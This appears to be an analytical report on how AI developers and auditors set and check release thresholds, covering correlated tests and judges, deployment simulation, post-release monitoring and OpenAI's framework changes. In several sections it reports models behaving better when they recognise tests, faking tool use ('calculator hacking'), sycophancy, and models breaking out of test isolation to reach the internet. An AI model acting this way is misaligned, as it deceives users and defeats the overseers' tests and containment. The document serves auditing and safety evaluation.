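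These tables are calculated from assumed values, not measured on real pipelines. The results depend heavily on the assumption that there are 49 bad checkpoints for every good one. If half of the 500 were acceptable, almost 99% of the checkpoints released by the same 12-test gate would be acceptable, even at a correlation of 0.4. A laboratory that tests a few carefully prepared candidates is probably closer to that case than a team that tests everything a training run produces. An auditor should ask the developer what it assumed about its candidates and tests, and on what evidence.

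### Evidence about shared mistakes

Public benchmark scores are a poor guide to ρ. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) reports a median correlation of only 0.22 between safety benchmarks for AI agents, and *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) finds that safety benchmarks with the same label often rank models quite differently. But *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reduces eight safety benchmarks across 134 models to three underlying factors, which suggests considerable overlap.

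None of these figures can be used as ρ in Pollanen's formula, because they describe mixtures of good and bad models, and ρ is the correlation among bad models alone or good models alone. Estimating ρ requires candidates already labelled acceptable or unacceptable. A low correlation between benchmarks may also mean that they measure different things, which gives little reassurance if only one of them measures the risk in the criterion.

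There is better evidence about LLM judges, because researchers can compare their verdicts with known answers. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on choosing the better of two responses. Each was right 91–93% of the time, but all three made the same mistake together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. The correlation between their errors averaged 0.56. Hossain and colleagues convert this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

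n / (1 + (n − 1)c),

where n is the number of judges and c the average correlation. For these three, the result is 1.4.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) found a similar result: nine models from seven families were equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with 99.99% for independent judges of the same quality. A unanimous panel in an evidence record is therefore much weaker evidence than it looks. Using judges from different companies doesn't solve the problem, since Hossain and colleagues found errors about as correlated across companies as within one. Adding weaker open models to the frontier judges made the panel's errors more independent, but on the main dataset the majority vote was more accurate with the three frontier judges alone.

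### Flaws that no test covers

Pollanen proves that a large enough test suite can reach any reliability target below 100%, provided more tests of the same kind exist. In that model, every bad candidate has some chance of failing each new test. Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, considers answers that must pass a series of checks, and allows for errors that the checks never catch. With such errors, reliability levels off below 100%, however many checks the developer adds.

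The limit on the share of releases that are acceptable can be low when bad candidates are common. Suppose 1% of the 1,000 bad candidates in Pollanen's main example have a flaw that no test covers. Those ten pass however many tests are run, and at most ten good candidates pass with them, so at most half of the releases are acceptable.

Han also calculates how much wrongly assuming independence understates the error rate. In one example, half the answers are correct before checking and each check misses 30% of the errors. After five checks, 0.24% of accepted answers would be wrong if the checks were independent, but 4.7%, about 20 times as many, would be wrong if the correlation between checks were 0.3. The theory implies that a gate should use a different kind of check, such as a tool or another source of evidence, before adding more of the same. That advice seems sound, although Han tested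 the theory only on synthetic data.

*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) tested models that check other models' answers and found that a given checker missed more as the model it checked became more capable. A miss rate measured on last year's chatbot may therefore understate the miss rate on this year's.

### Certifying a gate from labelled candidates

Pollanen's certificate avoids assumptions about hidden scores by testing the gate on candidates whose true status is known. It works as follows:

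1. The developer fixes the tests, their thresholds and a shortlist of possible gates, such as "11 of 12" and "12 of 12".
2. It collects labelled candidates that resemble those the gate will face. They must be independent of each other, and the developer can't have used them to design the gate.
3. For each gate, it counts how many unacceptable candidates get through and computes an upper bound U on q. It also counts the acceptable ones and computes a lower bound L on σ.
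4. It puts these pessimistic values into the formula for Π. The gate is certified if the result still meets the target.

Because the developer chooses a gate after seeing the results, each bound has to be stricter than usual. If the shortlist has 20 gates and the overall chance of error is limited to 5%, each of the 40 bounds can have at most a 0.125% chance of being wrong.

The procedure needs a lot of data. Suppose the target is 99%, there are 100 bad candidates for every good one, and L is 30%. The developer then needs about 221,000 bad candidates to certify the gate, even if it clears none of them. If L is 9.7%, the number rises to about 682,000. The number is proportional to the ratio of bad candidates to good ones, so about 2,200 would be enough at L = 30% if there were equal numbers of each.

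Even 2,200 flawed models is probably far more than a frontier laboratory could collect, and checkpoints from one training run don't automatically count as independent. Labelling is also expensive, since doctors might have to grade tens of thousands of conversations to establish whether a single version of the health chatbot meets its criterion. The certificate is more realistic for small models that a developer can produce and check cheaply.

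A gate that fails certification may still be good, since the developer may have too little data to certify it. A certificate applies to a candidate picked at random before testing, so it doesn't apply if 11 checkpoints clear the gate and the developer ships the one with the highest score.

### Certificates that an update is no worse

Balachandran (2026), in *Pay Only for Disagreement*, needs much less data because the question is easier: is the new model worse than the one already in use? Both models run on the same stream of real inputs. Where they give the same answer, they are both right or both wrong, so the update has made no difference. If Δ is the new model's error rate minus the old one's, and d is the share of inputs on which they disagree, then

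|Δ| ≤ d.

If the old and new models disagree on at most 0.5% of inputs, the new model's accuracy can't be more than 0.5 percentage points lower, and measuring disagreement requires no labels.

The developer first chooses a tolerance, say one percentage point. A program tracks the disagreements and returns "safe" if it can show that d is below the tolerance. Otherwise, people label a random sample of the disagreements, and the program computes a range of plausible values for Δ. It returns "safe" if the whole range is below the tolerance and "regression" if the whole range is above zero. The ranges remain valid however often the developer checks them, so the developer can stop as soon as the program returns a verdict, which the fixed-size test of the chatbot didn't allow.

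Balachandran replayed 4,290 streams of data on 715 pairs of old and new models. The method's range missed the true value in one stream, against an allowance of 5%. The method raised an alarm for 651 of 660 updates that were at least two points worse, and for none of the 2,406 cases in which the new model was no worse. When the update was within tolerance, 56% of audits needed no labels. The harder ones took a median of 327 labels, compared with 2,906 when people labelled every input. These were classification tasks, and the largest language models had only 1.4 billion parameters, so the results may not apply to frontier systems.

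Each audit records the tolerance, the confidence level, the final ranges, the verdict, when the audit stopped, and which inputs people labelled. A third party can use these values to recompute where the range crossed the tolerance. This makes the record more useful than a score alone, but recomputing the verdict doesn't show that the labels were right. The auditor should also check how staff chose the inputs to label. If they added some because users had complained, the guarantee no longer holds.

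A gate that only requires a new model to be no worse than the last one can pass an unsafe model. If the limit is 10 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations and the old chatbot gave 40, the new one could also give 40 and still pass. Thresholds taken from past performance have the same weakness. The allowed decline can also be far too large for rare harms. An allowance of one percentage point would permit 1,000 more seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations, a hundred times the chatbot's limit.

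Small losses can also accumulate under any gate that compares each version only with the one before. Balachandran divides the permitted chance of error among successive updates, so that the chance of any false verdict in the whole series stays below 5%. This does not limit the total loss that a series of correct verdicts could allow. Comparing each update with a fixed earlier version, as well as with the latest one, would limit that loss.

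The verdict also concerns an average, which can hide serious harm to a small group unless the developer tests that group separately. And the guarantee assumes the inputs don't change over time. When Balachandran simulated sudden bursts of different inputs, the ranges missed the true value in about 16% of streams. Restarting the calculation every 2,000 inputs reduced the misses to 6.5% of the 2,000-input periods.

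The method doesn't cover free text that a person or a model has to judge, which rules out most of what the health chatbot does. Two versions will rarely write exactly the same answer, so they would appear to disagree almost every time. But if the chatbot also sorted each user into "emergency", "see a doctor" or "treat at home", the developer could use the method on those labels.

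## Checking thresholds against what happens after release

A false clearance that gets past every test may still show up once people use the model. By then it is too late to prevent the first failures, but the developer can limit further ones and learn whether the gate's threshold was too lenient. The lesson is convincing only if the developer decided beforehand what to measure and which results would count against the threshold, because anyone can explain away a bad result afterwards. The procedure has four steps:

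1. Before release, the developer freezes a forecast of how often the candidate will fail in use, the grader that will count the failures, and the threshold that the forecast must meet. The release log stores all three, and an outside party holds a checkpoint.
2. After release, the developer applies the same grader to a random sample of real conversations.
3. The developer compares the observed failure rate with both the forecast and the risk criterion.
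4. The developer keeps or changes the threshold under a rule that it also wrote beforehand. The log records the old and new values, the results behind the change and the person who approved it.

The two comparisons in step 3 can have different results. If the forecast for the health chatbot was 2 seriously wrong answers per 100,000 conversations and the outcome was 8, the version met its criterion of 10, but the forecast was four times too low, and a similar error could let the next version exceed the criterion. If the forecast was 9 and the outcome was 12, the forecast was fairly good, but the threshold left too little margin.

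### Eighteen failures

Suppose the chatbot's gate releases any version with a forecast of at most 10 failures per 100,000 conversations. The forecast for a new version is 6, so the gate releases it. In the first 100,000 real conversations, the grader flags 18 answers as seriously wrong. If the true rate were exactly 10, the chance of 18 or more failures would be

P(X ≥ 18) = 1 − Σ e^(−10) 10^k / k!, summed from k = 0 to 17,

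which is about 1.4%. This is the Poisson formula for counts of rare, independent events. Bad luck could explain the result, but the version probably doesn't meet the criterion.

The developer also needs to know what share of seriously wrong answers the grader catches. Suppose doctors give it 50 answers that they know to be seriously wrong, and it catches 30 of them, or 60%. The 18 flags would then correspond to about 18 / 0.6 = 30 failures. With only 50 test answers, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 46% to 72%, which puts the estimate between 25 and 39 failures.

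These estimates assume that all 18 flags are correct. A grader that wrongly flagged one good answer in 10,000 would produce about 10 false flags, more than half the total. Doctors can check the flags by reading those 18 answers. They would have to read nearly 100,000 to find the 12 or so that the grader missed, so planting known bad answers is an easier way to estimate misses.

The same grader also produced the forecast, so when it found 6 failures before release there were probably about 10, which put the version already at its limit. Comparing the forecast with the outcome can't reveal this, because if the grader misses 40% of failures both times, both figures are too low and the forecast can still look accurate.

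The grader therefore needs its own validation. Caban (2026), in *Measurement Without Validity*, surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 did not report a chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. One such measure is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Caban proposes a minimum alpha of 0.80 for scoring that decides whether a system can go into use, and 0.70 for other safety scoring. These minimums are judgement calls, and graders can agree because they share a mistake, but an auditor has little basis for assessing the grader if the developer reports no figure.

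The developer could now correct the threshold for both problems. The outcome was three times the forecast, and the grader catches 60% of failures, so the next version's forecast should be at most

10 × 0.6 / 3 = 2

flagged answers per 100,000. The weak point is the factor of three, which comes from counts of 6 and 18. If each count came from 100,000 conversations, the true ratio could be anywhere from just over 1 to about 9. A developer who recalculated the threshold after every release would be reacting partly to noise.

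### The Basel zones

Bank supervisors deal with this noise by fixing the response to each range of results in advance. A bank that uses its own model of market risk forecasts a loss that it should exceed on only one trading day in 100. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulation, published rules in 1996 for checking these forecasts. Under the rules, the supervisor counts how many of the past 250 trading days had a loss larger than the forecast, a check called back-testing.

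Up to four such days puts the model in the green zone, and the bank does not have to hold extra capital. Five to nine puts it in the yellow zone. The bank then usually has to hold more capital, with the increase rising in steps for each additional day, although it can argue that the model was sound and the markets were unusual. Ten or more puts the model in the red zone, where the supervisor presumes that it is faulty and applies the largest increase. In the original rules, a bank multiplied its modelled risk by 3 to get its capital requirement, and a red result raised the multiplier to 4.

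The Basel Committee started the yellow zone at the smallest number of bad days for which an accurate model would have at least a 95% chance of producing that many or fewer, and the red zone where that chance reaches 99.99%. The table applies the same cutoffs to invented responses from a chatbot whose true rate is exactly at its limit.

| Zone | Bank: days with a loss above the forecast, out of 250 | Chatbot: failures in 100,000 conversations | Possible response for the chatbot |
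|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 0–4 | 0–14 | Keep the threshold |
| Yellow | 5–9 | 15–23 | Halve the threshold until an investigation finds the cause |
| Red | 10 or more | 24 or more | Withdraw the version and presume that the forecasting method is faulty |

The 18 flagged answers fall in the yellow zone, but the estimate of 30, which corrects for the grader's misses, falls in the red zone. The rule has to specify which count to use, or the developer could choose whichever zone it preferred.

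The zones can flag an acceptable model or pass a faulty one. An accurate bank model has about an 11% chance of leaving the green zone over 250 days, while a model whose forecasts fail on 3% of days, three times too often, has about a 13% chance of staying in it. A chatbot version exactly at its limit has an 8% chance of leaving the green zone, and one with twice the permitted rate has a 10% chance of staying in it. With monthly checks, the version at the limit would have about a 65% chance of leaving the green zone at least once in a year. A single yellow result is therefore a good reason to investigate but only weak evidence of a fault.

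Back-testing suits banks better than AI developers in some ways. A trading loss appears in the accounts, so no one has to grade it. A bank also gets about 250 outcomes a year to compare with its forecasts, while a laboratory may release a few major models a year. Both methods have the weakness that they count failures without regard to their size. A loss ten times the forecast counts the same as one just over it, and advice that could kill someone counts the same as any other seriously wrong answer.

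### Replaying old conversations with a new model

This procedure requires a forecast of behaviour in real use, which most safety tests don't provide. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) describes a way to make one, and *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, a research paper by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), gives the details.

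Deployment simulation starts with a random sample of recent conversations between users and the current model. A program cuts each conversation off after one of the user's messages and has the candidate model write the next reply. Graders then check the replies for known kinds of misbehaviour, and a separate automated audit looks for new kinds. The share of replies that show a given kind of misbehaviour is the forecast of its rate after release.

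Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering four models: GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. They tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful or sensitive content, such as hate or encouraging emotional dependence, and the other nine were mostly forms of dishonesty, such as lying about a tool's results. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies.

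The sample excluded business customers, software that uses OpenAI's models through an API, conversations with attached files, and users who don't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, so the forecasts cover only part of the traffic.

The study compares the simulation with two simpler methods. One assumes that each rate will match the previous model's. The other covers nine of the 20 categories and uses "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. OpenAI already used this set in launch decisions.

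### The registered forecasts

For GPT-5.4, the researchers registered their forecasts and statistical tests with the Open Science Framework, a public site where scientists deposit their plans. They filed the first version on 6 March 2026. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic and filed new forecasts on 20 April. Williams and colleagues report that nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day. The team therefore made the new forecasts without seeing the results, but after the model was in use.

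The paper says that the March registration came before the release. It also says that measurement began on 12 March, seven days after the release, which would put the release on 5 March. A difference in time zones may explain this, but an auditor would want exact timestamps for the registration and the release.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes in the figures for the simpler methods. One was a previous rate entered as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7. Both had made the simulation look better by comparison. The table gives the test results at each stage. A low p-value means that such a large advantage for the simulation would be unlikely if it were no better than the simpler method.

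| Forecasts | p-value against unchanged rates | p-value against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March, as first registered | 0.64 | 0.13 |
| April, before anyone saw the outcomes | 0.20 | 0.006 |
| Final, after the corrections | 0.66 | 0.047 |

The simulation never clearly beat the assumption that nothing would change. Its final advantage over Challenging Prompts is modest, and Williams and colleagues say this result isn't confirmatory, because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The March row matters most for a release gate because it contains the only forecasts that could have informed the decision to release GPT-5.4, and those forecasts didn't clearly beat either alternative.

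The simulation did better at predicting large changes. When a rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, it got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases (92%), compared with 7 of 13 (54%) for Challenging Prompts. Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were ties on extremism, where every model had scored zero, so the test couldn't predict any change. Over all 27 comparisons, including the small changes, the simulation was right 20 times and Challenging Prompts 16 times.

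The forecasts were often close to the real rates as well. OpenAI gives a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. The correlation between forecasts and outcomes was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, but a forecast of no change would probably also correlate well with the outcomes, because some faults are always much more common than others.

### Forecast 1.7, observed 35.2

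The simulation's largest error for GPT-5.4 was on "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic but behaves as though it had searched for something. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

A gate with a limit of 10 per 100,000 for this behaviour would have easily passed the model based on the forecast, but the released model's rate was three and a half times that limit. GPT-5.2's rate had been 11.0, so a gate that assumed no change would have held the model. This fault is less dangerous than bad medical advice, but a gate that used the same method for medical advice could fail in the same way.

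Applying the limit of 10 to all 20 categories gives a fairer picture. No one has proposed such a uniform limit, but the published rates allow the calculation.

| Forecasting method | Correct decisions | False clearances | False blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment simulation | 17 | 2 | 1 |
| Unchanged rates | 17 | 1 | 2 |

The simulation's other false clearance was for sexual content involving minors, where it forecast a rate of 7.9 and the actual rate was 12.3. Assuming unchanged rates led to the same mistake. Twenty categories for one model are too few to show which method is better, but they give no reason to replace the previous rate with the simulation. A cautious gate could require both rates to be below the limit. Here, it would have made the same mistakes as using unchanged rates alone, with one false clearance and two false blocks.

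A threshold strict enough to cover the error would be at about the lowest rate the method can be expected to measure. To protect a limit of 10 per 100,000 against forecasts that are 21 times too low, the gate would have to require a forecast below about 0.5 per 100,000, or 1 in 200,000. OpenAI says that its experiments couldn't be expected to measure behaviours rarer than that.

Williams and colleagues traced the error by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. These conversations came from the right period, so any remaining difference from real use had to come from the simulated setting, which accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect copy of the real setting, the worst error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect the main cause was software that generated replies differently from the live product, and say they have since fixed this. A threshold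 of 4 would cover a 2.5-fold error, so the fix could make the method much more useful for a gate, but only forecasts for later models can show whether it worked.

### Models that recognise a test

The study's strongest evidence for simulation concerns a different problem, which is that a model may behave better when it can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 complete transcripts and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. It labelled 98.9–100% of the transcripts from traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real traffic and 5.1% of those from simulated traffic.

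The clues were often obvious, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The mistakes on real traffic mostly involved people who were trying out the model or wanted help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test may not behave differently in one, so the researchers also looked for reasoning about oversight in the models' chains of thought, such as what a grader would want. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations and in 62–76% of runs in two groups of tests designed to provoke misconduct. They also judged that such reasoning affected the models' decisions more often in those tests than in the simulation.

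This is a good reason for the health chatbot's developer to test new versions on messages from real users instead of tidy medical exam questions. But traditional tests may not all have the problem to the same degree. OpenAI says many of its own are made from real traffic and don't have it, and the comparison didn't include Challenging Prompts.

### Forecasts by outsiders

An external auditor usually has no access to a company's conversations with its users. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in return for free use of ChatGPT. They took about 100,000 conversations, had each of five OpenAI models write a new final reply, and compared the failure rates in these replies with those in real use.

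The WildChat results were better than the age of the data would suggest. In Williams and colleagues' analysis of three of the models, the estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat estimates were also right about which of two models had the lower rate 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The forecast errors are still too large to check the chatbot's limit of 10 per 100,000 reliably. Sheahan and Carroll report that 95% of forecasts were within about a factor of 11 of the true rate, so an auditor would need a forecast below 0.9 per 100,000 to be confident that the true rate was below 10. A clean run of 100,000 conversations shows only that the rate on similar conversations is probably below 3 per 100,000. An auditor could be more confident that a very bad model exceeds the limit, since a forecast of 200 per 100,000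 would make a true rate below 10 very unlikely.

The method was much less accurate for behaviours connected with AI agents, such as inventing a tool's results or claiming to have finished a task. Its errors for these were about 37 times larger than for other behaviours. WildChat contains little work by AI agents, and about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages.

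Outsiders usually can't read a model's chain of thought. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error of forecasts of dishonest behaviour only slightly, from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0, but made forecasts of concealed uncertainty about three times worse. A developer could help auditors more by running a test the auditors choose on its private conversations and returning only the totals, but the auditors would have to trust the developer's sample.

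### What outcomes can't show

A developer can observe outcomes after release only for the versions that its gate released. Suppose a gate released 50 versions and held 20, and monitoring later shows that 2 of the 50 broke the risk criterion. The developer knows that 4% of its releases were bad, but not how many of the held versions were. If all 20 were bad, the gate cleared 2 of 22 bad versions, a false clearance rate of 9%. If all 20 were good, it cleared both bad versions, a rate of 100%. The false block rate could be anywhere from 0% to 29%.

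Developers don't learn how the versions a gate blocked would have performed after release, just as lenders never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. It can lead a developer to set the threshold too loose or too strict. A developer that sees no bad outcomes may conclude that the gate is too strict when it is actually working. If a developer instead tightens the threshold after every failure, it has no outcomes showing how many good versions the gate now blocks.

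Samples of conversations also can't give a useful estimate of how often rare disasters happen. A failure that happens once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of a million, but it would still happen often in a popular product. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week in 2025. If each had just one conversation a week, there would be about 50 such failures a week.

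Failure rates can also change because users' questions change. If the chatbot's failures rise from 8 to 18 per 100,000 during a flu epidemic, the new version may be worse, or users may be asking harder questions. Williams and colleagues found that a typical category varied more from week to week under the same model than it did between one model and the next, though they warn that changes to the models' instructions during the period may have contributed to this. The chatbot's developer can check by replaying the epidemic's conversations with the old version. If the old version also fails 18 times per 100,000, harder questions probably caused the rise.

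Finally, developers change safeguards while a model is in use. If the chatbot's developer adds a filter on day 10 that removes half the bad answers, the rate for the whole month combines results from two configurations. An auditor should compare the forecast only with answers given before the filter was added, which requires an operating log that records the hash of the configuration behind each answer.

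### Staged release and simulated use

A staged release gives a new version to a few people first and lets more people use it only if the results are good enough. This limits the harm from a bad version and lets the developer see outcomes for borderline candidates that it might otherwise have held back.

Small stages detect only large problems. If the 1,000 people in the chatbot's trial have 10 conversations each, a version that fails 30 times per 100,000 conversations will produce 3 failures on average and has a 5% chance of producing none. A version that fails 15 times per 100,000 has a 22% chance of producing none. The developer should therefore set the size of each stage and its stopping rule beforehand. A first stage with no failures is enough to justify starting the next one, but it is weak evidence that the version meets its limit. The trial users should also resemble the later ones,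 because volunteers who enjoy new technology may ask fewer questions about chest pain than the public does.

A developer can also simulate the use of the versions it held by replaying old conversations, which requires no release. It can then estimate how many of the 20 held versions would have met the criterion, and correct that estimate by measuring how far the simulation tends to be wrong for the versions it did release. This correction assumes that the simulation errs in the same way for held and released versions, which may not hold because the gate held some versions for behaving unusually.

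Simulation is harder for agents, which act on files, websites and other systems. Letting a blocked agent act on live systems could cause the harm the gate was meant to prevent. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, using about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. At first, when another model was given a real and a simulated session and tried to pick the real one, it chose the simulated one only 11.6% of the time. When the imitating model also had the original session, a copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only access to online services, the figure rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judging model could not tell the sessions apart. This is encouraging, but a session can look realistic and still give the wrong failure rate.

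To measure rare failures, the developer can sample more conversations from the situations where failures are most likely, then weight the results to correct for the oversampling. Suppose 2% of the chatbot's conversations mention symptoms of an emergency. Testing 50,000 of these would reveal as much about failures in emergencies as testing a random sample of 2.5 million conversations. It would reveal nothing about dangerous answers to questions that seemed harmless, so the developer would still need to test some of those conversations too.

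### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that had passed its tests, but the company had to withdraw it because it was sycophantic, meaning that it tried too hard to please users. Besides flattering them, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers felt the model's behaviour was "slightly" off, though none named sycophancy. OpenAI went ahead because of the users' response. It finished the rollout on 25 April, changed the model's instructions late on 27 April to reduce the sycophancy, and began restoring the old version the next day.

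No change to an existing threshold would have caught this, because OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy. The tests that could block a launch mostly concerned harm by malicious users. OpenAI also had tests for fabrication and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

The trial with real users failed because it measured whether people liked the answers, and people can like flattery. One change in the update had used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a training signal, which OpenAI thinks probably made the model more agreeable. A larger trial with the same measure might only have made the company more confident in the wrong decision.

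OpenAI responded by adding tests for sycophancy and planning an optional early trial for some updates. It also said it would treat problems such as deception and unreliability as grounds to block a launch, even when the only evidence was a tester's judgement and the measured results were good. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about language models, thought OpenAI's biggest mistake was relying on the automated tests and user trials over its testers' judgement.

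The new rule is sensible but harder to audit than a numerical threshold, because an auditor can't recompute whether a model "felt" wrong. OpenAI could make the rule easier to check by having each tester record a verdict before seeing the scores, and by requiring a named person to answer every objection before launch. An auditor could then find out how often objections stopped a release, and whether the objections OpenAI overruled turned out to be right.

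### The revision of OpenAI's framework

OpenAI also changed its rules for its most dangerous models. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, the company wouldn't deploy a model with "High" dangerous capability until safeguards had sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model at the "Critical" level, it also required safeguards during development. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says its Astra model reached that level in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* explains that a group of senior staff would review separate reports on a model's capabilities and safeguards, then advise the company's leaders, who made the decision.

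On 18 August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, OpenAI said it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). It said the tighter safeguards weren't solely a response to the breach (Free Press Journal, *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*). Its models were also approaching or crossing thresholds, many of which dated from 2023. Both explanations are plausible. If OpenAI had written down beforehand which events would trigger a revision, an auditor could check whether the breach was one of them.

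The breach happened before anyone had to decide whether to release the model, so a stricter release threshold wouldn't have prevented it. The changes OpenAI described that autumn put checks earlier. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by employees and public release, and requires a safety review before each move to the next stage. The company also stopped giving frontier models live internet access during training.

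Employee use now serves partly as a staged release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) reports that before a public launch, OpenAI examines the alerts its monitors raised while staff used the model. Employees may use a model quite differently from the public, but the alerts still come from real work with real tools.

Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that in August OpenAI announced stronger isolation of its systems and monitoring designed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. In September, a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited internet access. The monitors detected it, and EconoTimes reports that OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. The isolation failed, but the monitoring worked at least well enough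 to stop the run. A useful record would state how long detection took, so that an auditor could compare it with the 30-minute target.

An auditor who examines a release from this period first has to establish which rules applied. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers the company's legal duties, says that it and the Preparedness Framework together describe OpenAI's practices. OpenAI then announced further requirements in blog posts while it was still rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The decision record for each release should therefore identify the version of each framework and any later requirements that the reviewers applied. Otherwise the company could choose the most convenient rules afterward.

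### Article 72 of the EU AI Act

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to do some checking after release. They must set up a monitoring system in proportion to the risks, and actively collect and analyse data on the product's performance throughout its life to assess whether it still meets the Act's requirements. They must also include a monitoring plan in the technical documentation, which regulators can ask to see. The Act's requirements for high-risk systems don't apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the article will have little practical effect before then.

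Article 9 requires the provider to use the monitoring data when it reassesses risks, and Article 20 requires it to correct, withdraw or disable a system that it has reason to think breaks the rules. Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days of learning about them.

Article 72 doesn't require a forecast before release or a numerical comparison afterwards. If the health chatbot counted as high-risk, its developer might try to satisfy the article with a plan that relied mainly on complaints and incident reports. Such a plan would miss most of the 30 seriously wrong answers, because a user who receives confident but dangerous advice often has no reason to complain. A regulator or auditor should therefore check the plan for a random sample of conversations, a grader with a known error rate, and a stated result that would make the developer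 change the threshold.
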